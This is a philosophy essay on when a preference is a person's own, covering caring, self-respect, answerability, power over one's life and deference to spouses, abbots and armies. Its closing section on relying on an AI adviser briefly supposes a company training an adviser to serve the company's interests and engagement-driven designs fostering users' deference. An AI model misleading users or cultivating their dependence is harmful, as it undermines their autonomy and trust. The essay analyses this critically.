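A man obsessed with a former girlfriend follows her life closely. A message from her elates him, a rumour of her engagement terrifies him, and he does not want the feeling to fade. A woman whose partner beats her may worry about his health, defend him to the police and miss him when he is away. Both have lasting, structured emotions and desires centred on another person, so both seem to meet the definition of caring.

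Some of these cases can be resolved by looking more closely at what the emotions are about. If the man would be miserable to learn that his former girlfriend was happy with someone else, he cares about having her, not about how she fares. If the woman would feel only relief on hearing that her partner had moved abroad and was thriving, her constant attention to his moods was probably fear for herself. But some people really do love those who hurt them, and the man does still care about possessing his former girlfriend.

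Sripada discusses Patty Hearst, the heiress who robbed a bank at the direction of the radical group that had kidnapped and indoctrinated her. He suggests that the attitudes her captors drilled into her, rather than her deep self, motivated the robbery. This assumes that those attitudes were not cares. If she had spent ten years with the group, rejoicing in its successes and mourning its dead, they would seem to meet his definition of a care. Like Frankfurt's test, then, his definition cannot exclude attitudes that a hypnotist implanted. People's attachment to AI companions raises the same problem.

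It seems right to accept that the woman's love for her violent partner is her own. Her friends would be wrong to tell her that she doesn't really love him, but they can still say that he is dangerous and appeal to other things she cares about.

### When cares conflict

She may also care about her children, her work and her own safety. Sripada allows for this because, on what he calls the mosaic conception, a person's deep self can contain attitudes in open conflict. Helm also accepts some ambivalence, as long as enough of the pattern remains. But allowing for conflict doesn't settle which of two cares represents her standpoint.

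Sripada answers that people care about some things more than others. The unwilling addict presumably cares about pleasure, as most people do, but he cares far more about his health and relationships, so taking the drug does not express his deep self. This ranking can't depend only on which motive is strongest, or the craving would win. Sripada says briefly that it depends on the whole set of dispositions that make up each care, which would include the addict's dismay after he takes the drug. McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One’s Deep Self?*, objects that the theory gives the wrong result for real addicts, because it implies that people who are struggling to recover are responsible for their relapses. Frankfurt's addict is simpler than many real addicts, for whom drug use also brings company and relief from pain, which they may care about a great deal.

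Integration could settle some conflicts by favouring the care that fits best with a person's other attitudes. The woman's love for her children may support her friendships, her work and her plans, while her love for her partner threatens all of them. But a controlling partner often cuts a woman off from her friends and work until her life revolves around him. As he succeeded, her love for him would conflict with fewer of her other attitudes and so become more integrated.

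A person's past and present cares can also conflict. Before her illness, Irene may have been proud of a spotless house and refused to have animals in it. On the care account, her fondness for the cat takes priority, because an attitude that no longer produces any emotion or desire is no longer a care. Her daughter might object that the old standard connected fifty years of Irene's life, while the fondness for the cat connects only a few months. Jaworska cannot easily dismiss this objection, because she holds that cares get their standing from the way they hold a life together. She can reply, though, that an attitude Irene has lost no longer does this.

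### Whether caring earns protection

A four-year-old may love a stray dog that bites. Her love is her own, and losing the dog will hurt her, so her parents should take her grief seriously, but they do not have to let her keep the dog. Caring can therefore make a preference a person's own even when others are entitled to override it for her good.

*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* defends a stronger claim, that no procedure of rational reflection confers autonomy and that people act autonomously when care connects their passing desires to their system of value. If every care brought full protection from paternalism, the four-year-old would be fully protected too. A defender could say that she doesn't yet have a system of value in the required sense, but the more such a system requires, the less likely Irene is to still have one.

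Frustrating people's cares makes them unhappy, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason cares matter. Suppose the staff at the care home, who find the cat a nuisance, put a harmless drug in Irene's tea that ends her fondness for it. She feels no distress afterwards and spends her evenings contentedly watching television. The staff still seem to have wronged her. One could reply that loving something was itself good for her, so her welfare explains the wrong. That reply is less convincing if we replace the cat with an estranged son whom she worries about every day and who never visits. Ending the worry might improve her life overall, but doing it behind her back would still seem wrong.

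Caring about something seems to give a person a claim that others must weigh for her sake, even when meeting it would not be best for her, though it does not give her a veto. Some philosophers would say that such preferences are authentic but not autonomous. In Irene's case, what she cares about can be separated from the decisions that serve it. She may be unable to work out what a move to another home would mean, but the staff can do this for her and count losing the cat as a serious drawback. Her fondness for the cat does not qualify her to decide whether to stop taking her insulin.

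## Self-respect, answerability and independence as further requirements

Irene cannot decide about her insulin because she can no longer follow the reasons for and against taking it. Some people follow such reasons well, endorse what they decide, and still seem not to govern themselves. The best-known example comes from a 1994 article by Paul Benson. A woman is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and sometimes has emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, sincerely concludes that she is mentally unstable, and the medical science of the day supports him. She comes to believe him, loses confidence in her own decisions and withdraws from company.

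In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, a husband tricks his wife into thinking that she is losing her mind, so that she will not notice he is after something valuable hidden in her house. Allen (2008) explains in *Free Agency and Self-Esteem* that the wife would disown her loss of confidence if she discovered the plot, so a test like Christman's already covers her. The physician's wife in Benson's example, by contrast, has no plot to discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives, she reached her low opinion of herself through reasons that a respected scientific establishment accepted. Benson holds that her powers of reasoning are intact but that she lacks autonomy because she has lost her sense of her own worth.

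Allen replies that the misdiagnosed woman too would disown her loss of confidence if she learned that the diagnosis was wrong. Without some limit, this reply would count too many people as unfree. A man who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast would also change his mind on learning the truth, yet nobody thinks the forecast made him unfree. Allen therefore counts only misinformation that damages what he calls primary self-esteem, the ability to evaluate one's own abilities, character and conduct. A false diagnosis of one's own mind can make a person too mistrustful to use that ability, which a false forecast does not affect.

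With this amendment, Allen agrees with Benson that governing oneself requires a certain relation to oneself. They still disagree about whether the wife's reasoning is impaired. Benson, in correspondence that Allen reports, says the wife keeps her deliberative skills and has only stopped trusting herself to use them. This seems possible, since she might work out that she would enjoy a dinner party, that her hosts like her and that no harm would come of going, and still stay at home because she does not think her conclusions settle what she may do.

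Philosophers who accept Benson's verdict disagree about what else she needs. The least demanding proposals require a certain attitude towards oneself, and the most demanding require real power over one's circumstances.

### Self-worth and self-trust

Benson requires a sense of being worthy to act. A person has it when she regards herself as competent to answer for what she does, given the demands she thinks others may appropriately make of her. The physician's wife has lost this sense, presumably because she now regards her own explanations as symptoms. Shame can have a similar effect, since a deeply ashamed person wants to hide.

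Trudy Govier gives a reason to think critical reflection itself depends on such an attitude. Reflection can guide a person only if she relies on her own judgement, and she can rely on it only if her sense of her basic competence and worth survives criticism. Govier discusses women who blamed themselves after rape or incest and came to think less of their own judgement. Someone in that position may keep reflecting but not rely on her conclusions.

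Carolyn McLeod also requires self-trust, which she describes as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity. In her example, Anna is in turmoil after a miscarriage at six weeks. People often tell women in her position that the miscarriage was a blessing in disguise, or that at least they did not lose a baby. Because nobody takes her grief seriously, Anna comes to feel incompetent even to say what she feels. McLeod adds that the self-trust must be justified, so a person's autonomy depends partly on how competent she actually is, and someone who overrates her competence doesn't meet the requirement either.

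Daventry (2020) argues in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* that autonomy requires people to respect themselves as moral persons, as reasoners and as individuals whose own preferences and goals matter. On her account, a choice is not autonomous if a failure of self-respect is part of the best explanation for it. This makes the requirement easier to apply to a particular preference. When the physician's wife refuses an invitation because she thinks she is unfit for company, her refusal is not autonomous, but her taste in novels may be.

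Allen accepts that self-esteem matters but denies that freedom requires confidence in one's ability to explain oneself to others. He imagines Friedrich, who thinks himself a hopeless misfit and becomes a hermit. Friedrich had long meant to withdraw if society became intolerable to him, and he can still measure his conduct against his own ideals, but he knows he could never make anyone else understand. Allen thinks Friedrich acts freely.

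Benson has a partial answer, because his requirement covers only the demands a person thinks appropriate. If Friedrich has decided that other people's standards don't apply to him, he can satisfy nobody and still regard himself as fit to answer. If he thinks their standards do apply and that he is too worthless to meet them, he resembles the physician's wife more than Allen allows.

### Westlund's answerability

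Andrea Westlund doubts Bratman's view that policies speak for a person because they organise her life. Suppose a woman adopts an exercise regime because she is depressed about her weight. The regime might organise her life for years, but Westlund thinks we would naturally say that the depression is speaking and not the woman. Westlund raises a similar objection about someone who always defers to another person and whose only basis for deferring is itself deferential. If a critic questions this policy, the deferential person can only repeat the other person's point of view.

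Westlund concludes that autonomous people are disposed to hold themselves answerable to external critical perspectives for the commitments that guide their actions. The critic may be imaginary, and autonomy doesn't require people to justify everything they do on demand. Westlund describes two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. She considers only one of them autonomous, the one who is prepared to take up other people's criticisms even if their arguments never convince her.

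An autonomous person also does not have to win the argument. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, says that answerability takes some humility, an openness to finding that one cannot defend a commitment after all. It also takes more than skill in argument, since a deeply deferential person may be able to construct a good case for what she does without expecting herself to have one.

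Westlund presents her theory as content-neutral, since a person can be answerable for any commitment. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, doubts that it is neutral, because holding oneself answerable means applying a standard to oneself, and people disagree about when anyone owes an answer and to whom. He also thinks that a person must regard herself as competent and worthy to answer before she can hold herself answerable, so Westlund's requirement presupposes his own.

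Christman raised a related objection in the same symposium. If people need to face criticism only to have good grounds for their values, a machine that asked the right questions would serve as well as another person. If relations with other people matter in themselves, Westlund seems to rely on an ideal of social life that reasonable people reject. Christman suggests treating answerability as part of the competence that autonomy requires.

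Westlund replies that answerability describes how self-governing people function, and that they need not value it. She compares it to reflective endorsement, since philosophers who require people to endorse their desires on reflection don't require them to endorse that requirement. She accepts that her theory involves some standard for legitimate challenges, but says people can dispute the standard like anything else. She also wonders whether the line between neutral and weakly substantive theories is sharp.

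Westlund's reply is fair but incomplete. Neither she nor Benson rules out any preference in advance, and a monk who has vowed unquestioning obedience can still be willing to discuss the vow. But a person who was taught that entertaining doubts is sinful will find it much harder to become answerable than a person from an argumentative family. The answerability requirement therefore favours some upbringings over others.

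Stoljar, another contributor to the symposium, raises a practical version of this worry. Where girls have no right to schooling, women may never develop the disposition to answer criticism, and those who have it may never get a chance to use it. Westlund accepts that someone nobody has ever challenged can still be autonomous, since most of us hold some values that nobody has questioned. Her only comment on how the disposition develops is that most cultures are complex enough to offer some basis for criticism.

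### Limits on the content of preferences

Natalie Stoljar's own theory limits which norms can motivate an autonomous choice. As Daventry recounts, she discusses a group of women who had abortions after having sex without using the contraception available to them. Kristin Luker had argued that taking this risk was rational, because society stigmatised sexually active women, which gave them a reason to avoid contraception. Stoljar agrees that the choice was rational but denies that it was autonomous, because the women were acting on false norms about female sexuality that they had absorbed.

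This judgement depends on why the women took the risk. If another woman avoided contraception only because it made her ill, Stoljar's objection would not apply to her. But Stoljar has to explain why a false norm should undermine autonomy when a false weather forecast does not. The most likely explanation is that a norm about women's worth affects how a woman weighs everything else, including her own wishes. If so, part of the damage is to her sense of self-worth, and Benson might be able to explain that part without judging the norm itself.

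Sonya Charles, cited in the encyclopedia entry, defends a strong substantive test under which nobody can autonomously prefer subservience. Thomas Hill, whom the entry groups with Anita Superson, explains the failure as a special kind of moral mistake, in which a person does not treat herself as equal to others.

Susan Babbitt appeals to people's objective interests instead. She asks what a habitually servile woman would choose if she had full information, reasoned well about means and ends, and could vividly imagine the results of every option. Babbitt thinks the woman would still choose to serve, because inferiority is part of her sense of self. She could choose what is in her interest only after that sense of self was transformed.

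Babbitt's argument supports Quante's point that imagined reflection carries over any deep distortion in the person's own standards. It also shows how far these theories move from the ordinary idea of a preference being one's own. The woman would now reject the preference that Babbitt wants to promote, and would have it only after becoming a rather different person. The preference may well be better for her, but it is hard to see how it is already hers.

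### Actual power over one's own life

Marina Oshana argues that whatever a person's attitudes or preferences, she is not autonomous unless she has real power over the important affairs of her life. Oshana describes a woman living under the Taliban who is not allowed to support herself or have legal custody of her children, has no say in their schooling, and can travel only with a male relative and with permission. Oshana thinks this woman lacks autonomy even if she endorses the arrangement, because she can live by her own plan only as long as someone else allows it.

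On Oshana's view, the content of a person's preferences makes no difference to whether they are autonomous. A newly released prisoner who wants to go back to prison is autonomous once he is out, provided that he is mentally competent. Other philosophers also look outside the person's mind. Susan Brison holds that people have less autonomy when their society gives them too few significant options. Westlund's later *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* argues that authority over one's own choices depends partly on recognition by others, so a woman has less control over her life if nobody treats her refusals as refusals. In *Ghost-Written Lives* (2023), Michael Garnett argues that some forms of deference undermine autonomy by creating a relation in which one person rules another.

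Meyers objects that some people thrive on resisting oppressive norms. Oshana could reply that such people still need someone else's permission to travel. Christman objects that Oshana counts people as autonomous only in an egalitarian society, and so turns a political ideal into a definition of autonomy.

Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, draws a distinction that is more useful than either objection for the question of whose preference it is. Suppose someone decides for her own reasons to get out of her chair, and discovers that a villain has tied her to it. She has what Wilson calls psychological autonomy, which is control over one's choices, but lacks external autonomy, which concerns her dealings with the world outside her mind.

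Oshana's requirement is plausible for external autonomy. But the woman under the Taliban may want her daughters to go to school, and her powerlessness gives us no reason to doubt that this wish is hers. So although the requirement is in one way the most demanding of the four, it is the least useful for deciding whether a particular preference is a person's own.

### The objection from respect

Many philosophers think that these requirements are disrespectful. Friedman argues that if two theories of autonomy are about equally convincing, we should prefer the neutral one, because a demanding theory will lead us to see more people as "failures at personhood". Christman considers a woman who reasons competently and has accepted a subservient role out of sincere religious devotion. He says that denying her autonomy is tantamount to silencing her. *Answerability*, a chapter by Stoljar, calls the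 result an "agency dilemma", in which oppressive circumstances seem to undermine people's autonomy, but saying so seems to erase their agency.

Daventry asks how such theories disrespect anyone. A theory that denies autonomy to people who have it may be disrespectful, but we would need to know that the theory is false before accusing it of disrespect, so the accusation cannot show that it is false. Nobody accuses Frankfurt of disrespecting the unwilling addict by calling him unfree. Critics need to identify people whose autonomy we must recognise before we know what autonomy is, and Daventry doubts that they can. Believing oneself autonomous is not enough, since some people who believe this will fail the standards of even neutral theories.

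This argument works against a general charge of disrespect, but less well against one form of it. Christman and others use "autonomy" to mark the people whose decisions should stand. We are already confident that competent adults' decisions about their own lives should normally stand, whichever theory is right. If a theory of autonomy in that sense implied otherwise, we would have a non-circular reason to reject it. Much therefore depends on whether judging someone's preference non-autonomous permits others to override it.

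Defenders of the requirements say that people who don't meet them still have the right to make their own choices. Suzy Killmister argues that people have their standing as political equals because they have the capacity for autonomy, whether or not they exercise it. Oshana separates political autonomy, a person's status in relation to the state, from personal autonomy. Daventry describes the difference as one between having the authority to govern oneself and actually doing so, and thinks the first requires less. The physician's wife would then keep the right to refuse an invitation even though her refusal is not autonomous.

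James Rocha illustrates the point with Clayton Bigsby, a character in a sketch by the comedian Dave Chappelle. Bigsby is blind and black, believes he is white, and writes books defending white supremacy. Rocha thinks that Bigsby would not be autonomous even after learning his race, because his deepest values would then be directed against him. But brainwashing or coercing him into better opinions would not make him autonomous, since he would not have chosen them autonomously. The only way to help him govern himself is to reason with him, which is also how we would treat someone we considered autonomous.

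This reply limits what the demanding tests can do. If others must defer to people's preferences because of their capacity for autonomy, those tests no longer determine when deference is due. They can still help us see what an unjust upbringing has done to someone and what society owes her, but a friend deciding whether to respect a preference will have to rely on a more modest theory.

The reply is also easier to accept in theory than to follow in practice. Humphries (2025) notes in *Defending Relational Autonomy* that critics often see theories like Oshana's as especially vulnerable to the charge of paternalism. An essay in The Philosopher describes how development programmes that ignored women's desires have increased their workloads and their exposure to violence. Some programmes denied loans to girls who left school early, without finding out that the girls faced violence at school or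 expected more economic security from marriage. These planners may never have read a theory of autonomy, but anyone who has decided that a girl's preference is not really her own has less reason to ask her about it.

In Benson's example, the physician harmed his wife by treating what she said as a sign of her condition, although he did so sincerely and on good authority. A friend who told her that her wish to stay at home was not really hers would also be claiming to know her mind better than she does. Christman points out that whether the target of paternalism is autonomous can depend on what the paternalist does. If self-worth is part of autonomy, friends can reduce a person's autonomy by the way they express doubts about it. They would do better to ask for her opinion and act on it where they can, which might restore some of her lost confidence.

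Defenders also say that we can respect people on grounds other than their autonomy. Daventry uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect, which is giving a person proper weight when deciding how to act, and appraisal respect, which is thinking well of her. Everyone is owed recognition respect, and Daventry thinks that it does not depend on exercising autonomy. We can also admire how skilfully a woman chooses among bad options, which is appraisal respect, and still think that her upbringing has limited her autonomy. Stoljar criticises the society that taught those norms to the women in Luker's study, and does not blame the women.

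Meyers adds that demanding theories leave victims of injustice with the work of restoring their own autonomy. Daventry answers that the people who cause or benefit from oppression have at least as strong a duty to do that work. She also thinks it would be patronising to pretend, out of politeness, that an oppressed woman has all the self-government she could want. This is persuasive if the woman agrees that something is missing, but if she does not, other people are still contradicting her about her own life, and they need better evidence than her membership of an oppressed group.

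### Confident people who have absorbed demeaning norms

The opposite objection is that the self-worth and answerability requirements are too easy to meet. Suppose Tomas, the son of farm labourers, has absorbed the view that people from families like his do not belong at university, and he turns down a place. He is proud of his family, explains his decision well and listens to teachers who disagree. He considers himself competent to answer for his conduct by the standards he accepts, so he meets Benson's requirement. If he is really open to criticism, he also meets Westlund's. Stoljar raises the same objection about the beauty-conscious student, who may be confident that she can answer for herself by the fashion industry's norms.

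Westlund recognises that people can take pride in a lowly role, so in one sense they lack self-worth and in another they depend on the role for it. She prefers not to require a separate attitude of self-worth, and treats answerability as itself a form of self-respect. But she thinks overconfidence can undermine autonomy just as self-doubt can. On her view, Bigsby fails because he cannot consider that he might be wrong. Tomas would fail too if he had a ready answer to every objection but never wondered whether any of the objections was right.

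If Tomas does wonder and still declines the place, only a stronger requirement will exclude him. McLeod might say that he underrates his own competence, and Daventry that he does not respect himself fully as a reasoner. To agree with either, we have to judge that he could do the work and that the norm about families like his is false. Both judgements may be easy to defend in his case, but Tomas would dispute them.

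Even if his preference is not autonomous, the university must not enrol him against his will. It may write to him again next year or introduce him to students from similar families, even if his preference is fully autonomous. The stronger requirements make more difference to what the university may conclude from his refusal than to how it may treat him. If he declined because he had absorbed a demeaning norm, his refusal is no evidence that the university gives families like his a fair chance.

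## Whether a person can autonomously prefer servitude or total deference

Tomas followed a demeaning norm in one decision but made his other decisions himself. Some people hand nearly all their decisions to someone else and say they want to. The best-known example is the Deferential Wife, from Thomas Hill's 1973 essay *Servility and self-respect*. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his career. She tends not to form interests or values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. In a passage that Daventry quotes, Hill adds that she readily agrees that women are at least men's equals in mind and body, but she thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is glad and proud to do it.

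Hill was puzzled because servility looks like a moral defect, yet if a servile person sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems entitled to complain. His answer, restated in *Self-respect reconsidered*, is that she fails to appreciate her equal basic rights as a human being, either because she does not know she has them or because she values them too little. The deferential wife could be making either mistake, since she can believe that women are as clever and strong as men and still think her wishes have less claim than her husband's.

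If Hill is right, something is wrong with the way the wife regards herself, but it doesn't follow that her preference is not her own or that she lacks autonomy. Hill compares servility with arrogance, and an arrogant man's high opinion of himself is usually his own.

In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett first sets aside the cases that are easy to explain. If the husband threatened his wife, or if deferring to him were the best of several bad options, the problem would lie in her circumstances, as it does for someone who hands her purse to a mugger. Garnett thinks most women who enter very unequal relationships are probably in this position. The harder case is a woman who would choose deference even if she had good alternatives, because she regards it as an ideal or a duty.

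### Monks, soldiers and slaves

People who are troubled by the wife's deference often accept obedience in other settings. Garnett describes a woman who has always dreamt of serving her country. She freely enlists in wartime and goes to a combat zone, where the army shoots deserters and her superiors control most of what she does. This control is part of the life she wanted, and Garnett calls such a person autonomously nonautonomous.

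Monastic obedience resembles servitude but is less forcible. A man might work as an accountant for ten years, enter a monastery at thirty and, after a trial period, vow to obey the abbot. He could still leave, though he would be ashamed to, and he would refuse an order to hurt anyone. Most people would say he is living the life he chose.

A man who sells himself into slavery also chooses a life of obedience, but John Stuart Mill thought that others should not respect his choice. Mill writes in *On Liberty* that people should generally warn a person who risks danger rather than forcibly stop him, but he makes an exception for slavery. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, reads Mill as objecting less to the man's submission than to his using one free choice to give up all later ones.

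Mill's argument is about what other people should uphold. It shows that respect for a man's liberty is a poor reason for helping him to end it, but not that nobody can autonomously want to be a slave. A court could refuse to enforce the man's sale of himself into slavery and still accept that he had thought about it carefully and meant it.

### Why the tests disagree

The main tests give different verdicts on the wife, and some of them also treat the monk differently from her.

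| Test | The Deferential Wife | The monk |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Passes, because she wants her husband's wishes to move her | Passes, if he is wholehearted about his vow |
| Acceptance on reflection (Christman) | Probably passes, since nothing suggests that her upbringing would alienate her from her role | Probably passes, since he chose the life as an adult who knew another |
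| Responsiveness to reasons | Uncertain: she may be unable to see her own interests as a reason to refuse her husband | Passes, since he would recognise and act on a reason to disobey |
| Caring | Passes, if she cares about her husband or her role | Passes, if he cares about God or the community |
| Self-respect (Hill, Daventry) | Fails | Passes, if he does not obey out of a belief that he matters less than others |
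| Answerability (Westlund) | Fails, if all her reasons are her husband's | Passes, if he can take up criticism of his vow |
| Real power over one's life (Oshana) | Fails | Seems to fail while he lives under the abbot's orders |

Garnett explains the split as a dilemma. Some theories hold that a person governs herself when her real or authentic self is in charge, and they identify that self by how her attitudes are arranged or how she came to have them. But people can arrange their attitudes around almost anything. If a wife's deference goes deep enough, these theories have to count it as part of her self and conclude that she governs herself by deferring.

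Other theories say that the wife lacks autonomy because her values are false. They have to explain why being wrong is a failure to govern oneself, since a country can govern itself badly and still be independent. In Sonya Charles's version, false beliefs undermine autonomy only if they lead to subordination and help to perpetuate oppression. Garnett replies that someone who believes she ought to sell herself into servitude tomorrow may not govern herself for long, but that nobody has yet given a reason to doubt that she governs herself today.

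It also seems doubtful that obedience itself makes the wife's case worse than the monk's. Suppose instead that the monk's parents gave him to the monastery when he was six, he has never spoken to anyone outside it, and he obeys because he thinks himself worthless. Suppose the wife practised law for ten years, read Hill's essay, kept her own savings and then chose a marriage in which her husband would decide. Many people would now be more confident about her autonomy than about his. Our reactions to the original pair probably depend on several differences in how each came to defer and continues to defer.

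### Garnett's account of deference

Garnett tries to avoid the dilemma by defining self-rule as not being under someone else's rule. The wife treats her husband's wanting something as an especially weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. If he had wanted different guests, she would have had an equally weighty reason to invite them. A robber's victim similarly has reason to do whatever the robber demands, but her reason comes from his threat, while the wife supplies her own.

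On this definition, love is different from deference. Garnett imagines a woman whose elderly father wants to move in with her, although his complex medical needs would be better met in a care home. She defers to him if she takes him in simply because he wishes it, whereas care for his interests would lead her to refuse. Similarly, a wife who puts her husband's interests far above her own but hides his cigarettes is devoted without being deferential. If he does nothing comparable for her, Garnett thinks the problem with their marriage is injustice, not a lack of autonomy on her part.

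Garnett concludes that a deferential choice, such as a wife's choice to do what her husband wants, lacks first-order autonomy because someone else's will determines what the person does. The wife's choice can still have second-order autonomy if she chose to defer and could set her husband's wishes aside. Garnett thinks a fully self-authored life requires both kinds of autonomy, so she partly misses that good even though she chose to defer.

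This explains why people disagree about her, but it also applies to the monk, who treats the abbot's orders as weighty reasons whatever they are about. The monk might well agree, since he took the vow to give up his own will. It is harder to agree that he has lost part of his authorship of his life by keeping the promise he organised it around. Garnett's distinction is easier to defend as a description of two things a person can control than as a ranking of lives.

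### Four differences between deferential people

The example of the Deferential Wife combines several features that need not go together.

Choosing to defer is different from continuing to defer. Walsh's theory assesses a choice when the person makes it, while she maintains it and as it extends into the future. At each stage, Walsh asks whether the person is competent to appraise her own life and whether she can engage with perspectives other than her own. In one of Walsh's examples, a woman treasures her own arranged marriage but refuses to arrange one for her daughter. On Walsh's theory, the woman may now be autonomous in staying, even though other people forced her into the marriage. A nun who vowed obedience when she was young can be autonomous in obeying today if she can still see that she could do otherwise, even if she thinks leaving would be wicked and is certain that she never will.

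Walsh therefore answers the paradox of choosing not to choose by saying that the autonomous person continues to make that choice. This fits ordinary obedience well, but Walsh is less clear about the person who sells himself into slavery. She says that a person cannot autonomously abdicate the choices of her future self. If she means only that the slave will lack autonomy after the sale, everyone can agree. If she means that his decision to sell himself was not autonomous, she has ruled out a preference because of its content, which her procedural theory is supposed to avoid.

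Someone may also defer in one domain or in all of them. Couples often let one partner decide about money and the other about holidays, but Hill specifies that the wife's deference is not part of such an exchange. A person who defers only about money still makes many other decisions, and she can use what she learns from them about her own wants to judge whether the arrangement is working. If she defers about everything, including whether to keep deferring, she has nothing left to judge it by. The monk obeys for most of his day, but he keeps his own conscience and so doesn't defer about everything.

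The main difference between Mill's slave and the monk is that the slave cannot change his mind. But irrevocability alone does not make a choice suspect, since having a child is also irrevocable and can be chosen autonomously. By selling himself, the slave also gives up the authority to make all his later decisions. Garnett's soldier cannot leave her post either, but she has not given the army authority over the rest of her life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives, Marilyn Friedman accepts that a woman may autonomously stay with an abusive partner because of religious norms about marriage, even if she sees that staying endangers her future autonomy. She may rank that autonomy below other things she values. Friedman adds that coercion makes it less likely that a person's reflection reliably shows what she cares about.

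Finally, a person may defer for reasons of her own or have no view of her own at all. Garnett describes a woman who has always wanted a grand house, couture clothes and a traditional marriage. She marries a man who wants his wife to live this way, and she seems to obey him in everything. But if he proposed moving to a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband. She appears to defer only because his wishes match a plan she already had.

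Suppose the Deferential Wife's husband grew tired of deciding and told her to choose the guests herself. If she invited the friends she had missed, that would show she had views and had set them aside. If she spent the week trying to guess whom he would like her to choose, it would be hard to find any view of her own for her deference to override. Westlund's distinction between two women who both accept subordination but are not equally ready to answer for it applies here. In *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), she also argues that self-abnegating deference damages people's capacity for fully reciprocal relationships, and the husband in this example has nobody to disagree with even when he would like to.

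### How much disagreement remains

Suppose Margaret, the former lawyer, chose her deferential marriage as an adult, could leave it, can explain it to critics, and has opinions she sets aside when her husband disagrees. Joan went from her father's house to her husband's at eighteen. She has no money and has never imagined living differently. When anyone asks why she obeys her husband, she can only repeat what he says.

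Most of the philosophers discussed here would deny that Joan's deference is autonomous, though for different reasons. A theory like Frankfurt's is the main exception, since Joan may be perfectly satisfied with her motives.

They still disagree about Margaret, but less than it seems. Her preference could pass Friedman's threshold for autonomy, and Walsh and Westlund would also count it as autonomous. Garnett would call her choice of marriage autonomous, but not her daily choices within it. Oshana would say that she isn't autonomous, because she is in fact subservient, whether or not she wants to be. Friedman, Garnett and Oshana could all accept that Margaret chose her life and that her husband controls much of it, but they differ about which of these facts the word "autonomous" should describe.

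Catriona Mackenzie makes a similar suggestion. According to the encyclopedia entry, she divides autonomy into self-determination, which concerns a person's opportunities; self-governance, which concerns her skills; and self-authorization, which concerns whether she regards herself as having authority over her life. Margaret may have the skills and the sense of authority but few opportunities to use them while she stays married. The entry notes that this division leaves open whether someone with only one of the three is fully autonomous.

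Two disagreements about Margaret are more than verbal. Stoljar and Charles would still deny that her preference is autonomous if a false norm about women led to it. Serene Khader thinks a woman like Margaret needn't lack autonomy, and that critics of her choice should object that it is bad for her.

The other disagreement is about what outsiders may do. Most of these philosophers think Margaret's friends can argue with her but must accept her decision. Walsh quotes a passage in which Oshana allows that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed to protect a competent person's autonomy from her own conduct. If that applied to Margaret, her friends could override her considered decision to protect her autonomy. It seems better to accept that Margaret has the authority to choose a life in which she will have less control, and to limit what her husband can do with the control she gives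 up. Mill's argument supports one such limit, that nobody should help him hold her to the arrangement once she wants to leave.

### Handing judgement to an AI adviser

A person could come to rely on an AI adviser about as completely as the Deferential Wife relies on her husband. Suppose Nadia asks an AI which job to take, how to answer her sister's messages and whether to have a second child, and then does what it recommends.

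Garnett distinguishes deferring to an expert's judgement from deferring to someone's will. He imagines a patient whose doctor recommends one medicine and then leaves the room. The patient reads an email on her screen and learns that she bears him a grudge, hopes the medicine will harm him and thinks another one would be best. If he still defers to her judgement, he will take the other medicine. Nadia seems to be in the patient's position rather than the wife's, because she wants a judgement about her own interests.

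Garnett adds that deferring to someone's judgement can also undermine autonomy, though he offers no theory of when it does. One danger is deception. If a company trains the adviser to recommend whatever suits the company, Nadia serves the company's will while believing she is following good advice. Like the patient before he saw the email, she would be misled rather than servile.

Another danger remains even if the company is honest. *The Abnegated Self* considers people who seem to transfer their agency outside themselves by giving themselves up to another person, to external pressures or to an idea. If this can happen when nobody rules the person, Nadia could lose some control over her life without any other person gaining it.

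Nadia has a better reason to defer than the wife has, because her adviser is usually right. The wife does what her husband wants because he wants it, whether or not he has good judgment. Whether two medicines are safe together doesn't depend on Nadia, and relying on a good adviser about this helps her do what she already wants. But whether she should have a second child depends partly on what she values. The adviser can learn her values only from what she tells it and from her past choices, and the longer she follows its recommendations, the more those choices reflect its earlier advice. Its predictions of her choices may then become more accurate while providing less evidence that the choices suit her.

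Garnett points out that two people cannot defer completely to each other. If each wants only what the other wants, neither can ever form a wish. Nadia and a system designed to satisfy her preferences are in roughly this position if she prefers to do what it suggests. The system would probably still make a suggestion, and Nadia would adopt it. But her preference would then follow the suggestion, although the developer intended the suggestion to follow her preference.

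An AI adviser will also answer almost any question at any time. A husband has no opinion about many things, and Garnett notes that the Deferential Wife may make many of her daily choices without deferring. Even a monk has some hours when nobody tells him what to do. Nadia's deference to the adviser can spread from tax forms to friendships without her ever deciding that it should. She never makes a choice, like the monk's vow, that she could later examine and reaffirm.

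Nadia can stop deferring to her adviser at any time, so Mill's objection to slavery does not apply to her. But stopping is easier for someone who has kept making some of her own decisions. The skills of self-discovery and self-direction that Meyers describes need exercise, and a reliable adviser leaves Nadia fewer occasions to use them. If she began to worry that she relied on the adviser too much, she might defer to the adviser on that question too.

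Husbands and abbots can also strengthen the wish to defer, for example when an abbot preaches that obedience is a virtue. The developer of an AI adviser can test many versions on many users and keep those people return to most often, which could strengthen the wish to defer without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues found favourable ratings for potentially disempowering conversations, but we cannot tell from these ratings whether the system produced a desire to defer or attracted people who already had one.

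That difference matters to Nadia's case. If she was tired of agonising over decisions and sought guidance, her deference is fairly similar to the monk's. If the adviser's confident answers gradually led her to distrust her own judgement, she is more like the physician's wife, who sincerely believed she was unfit to judge. In both cases, she would say she prefers to rely on the adviser.

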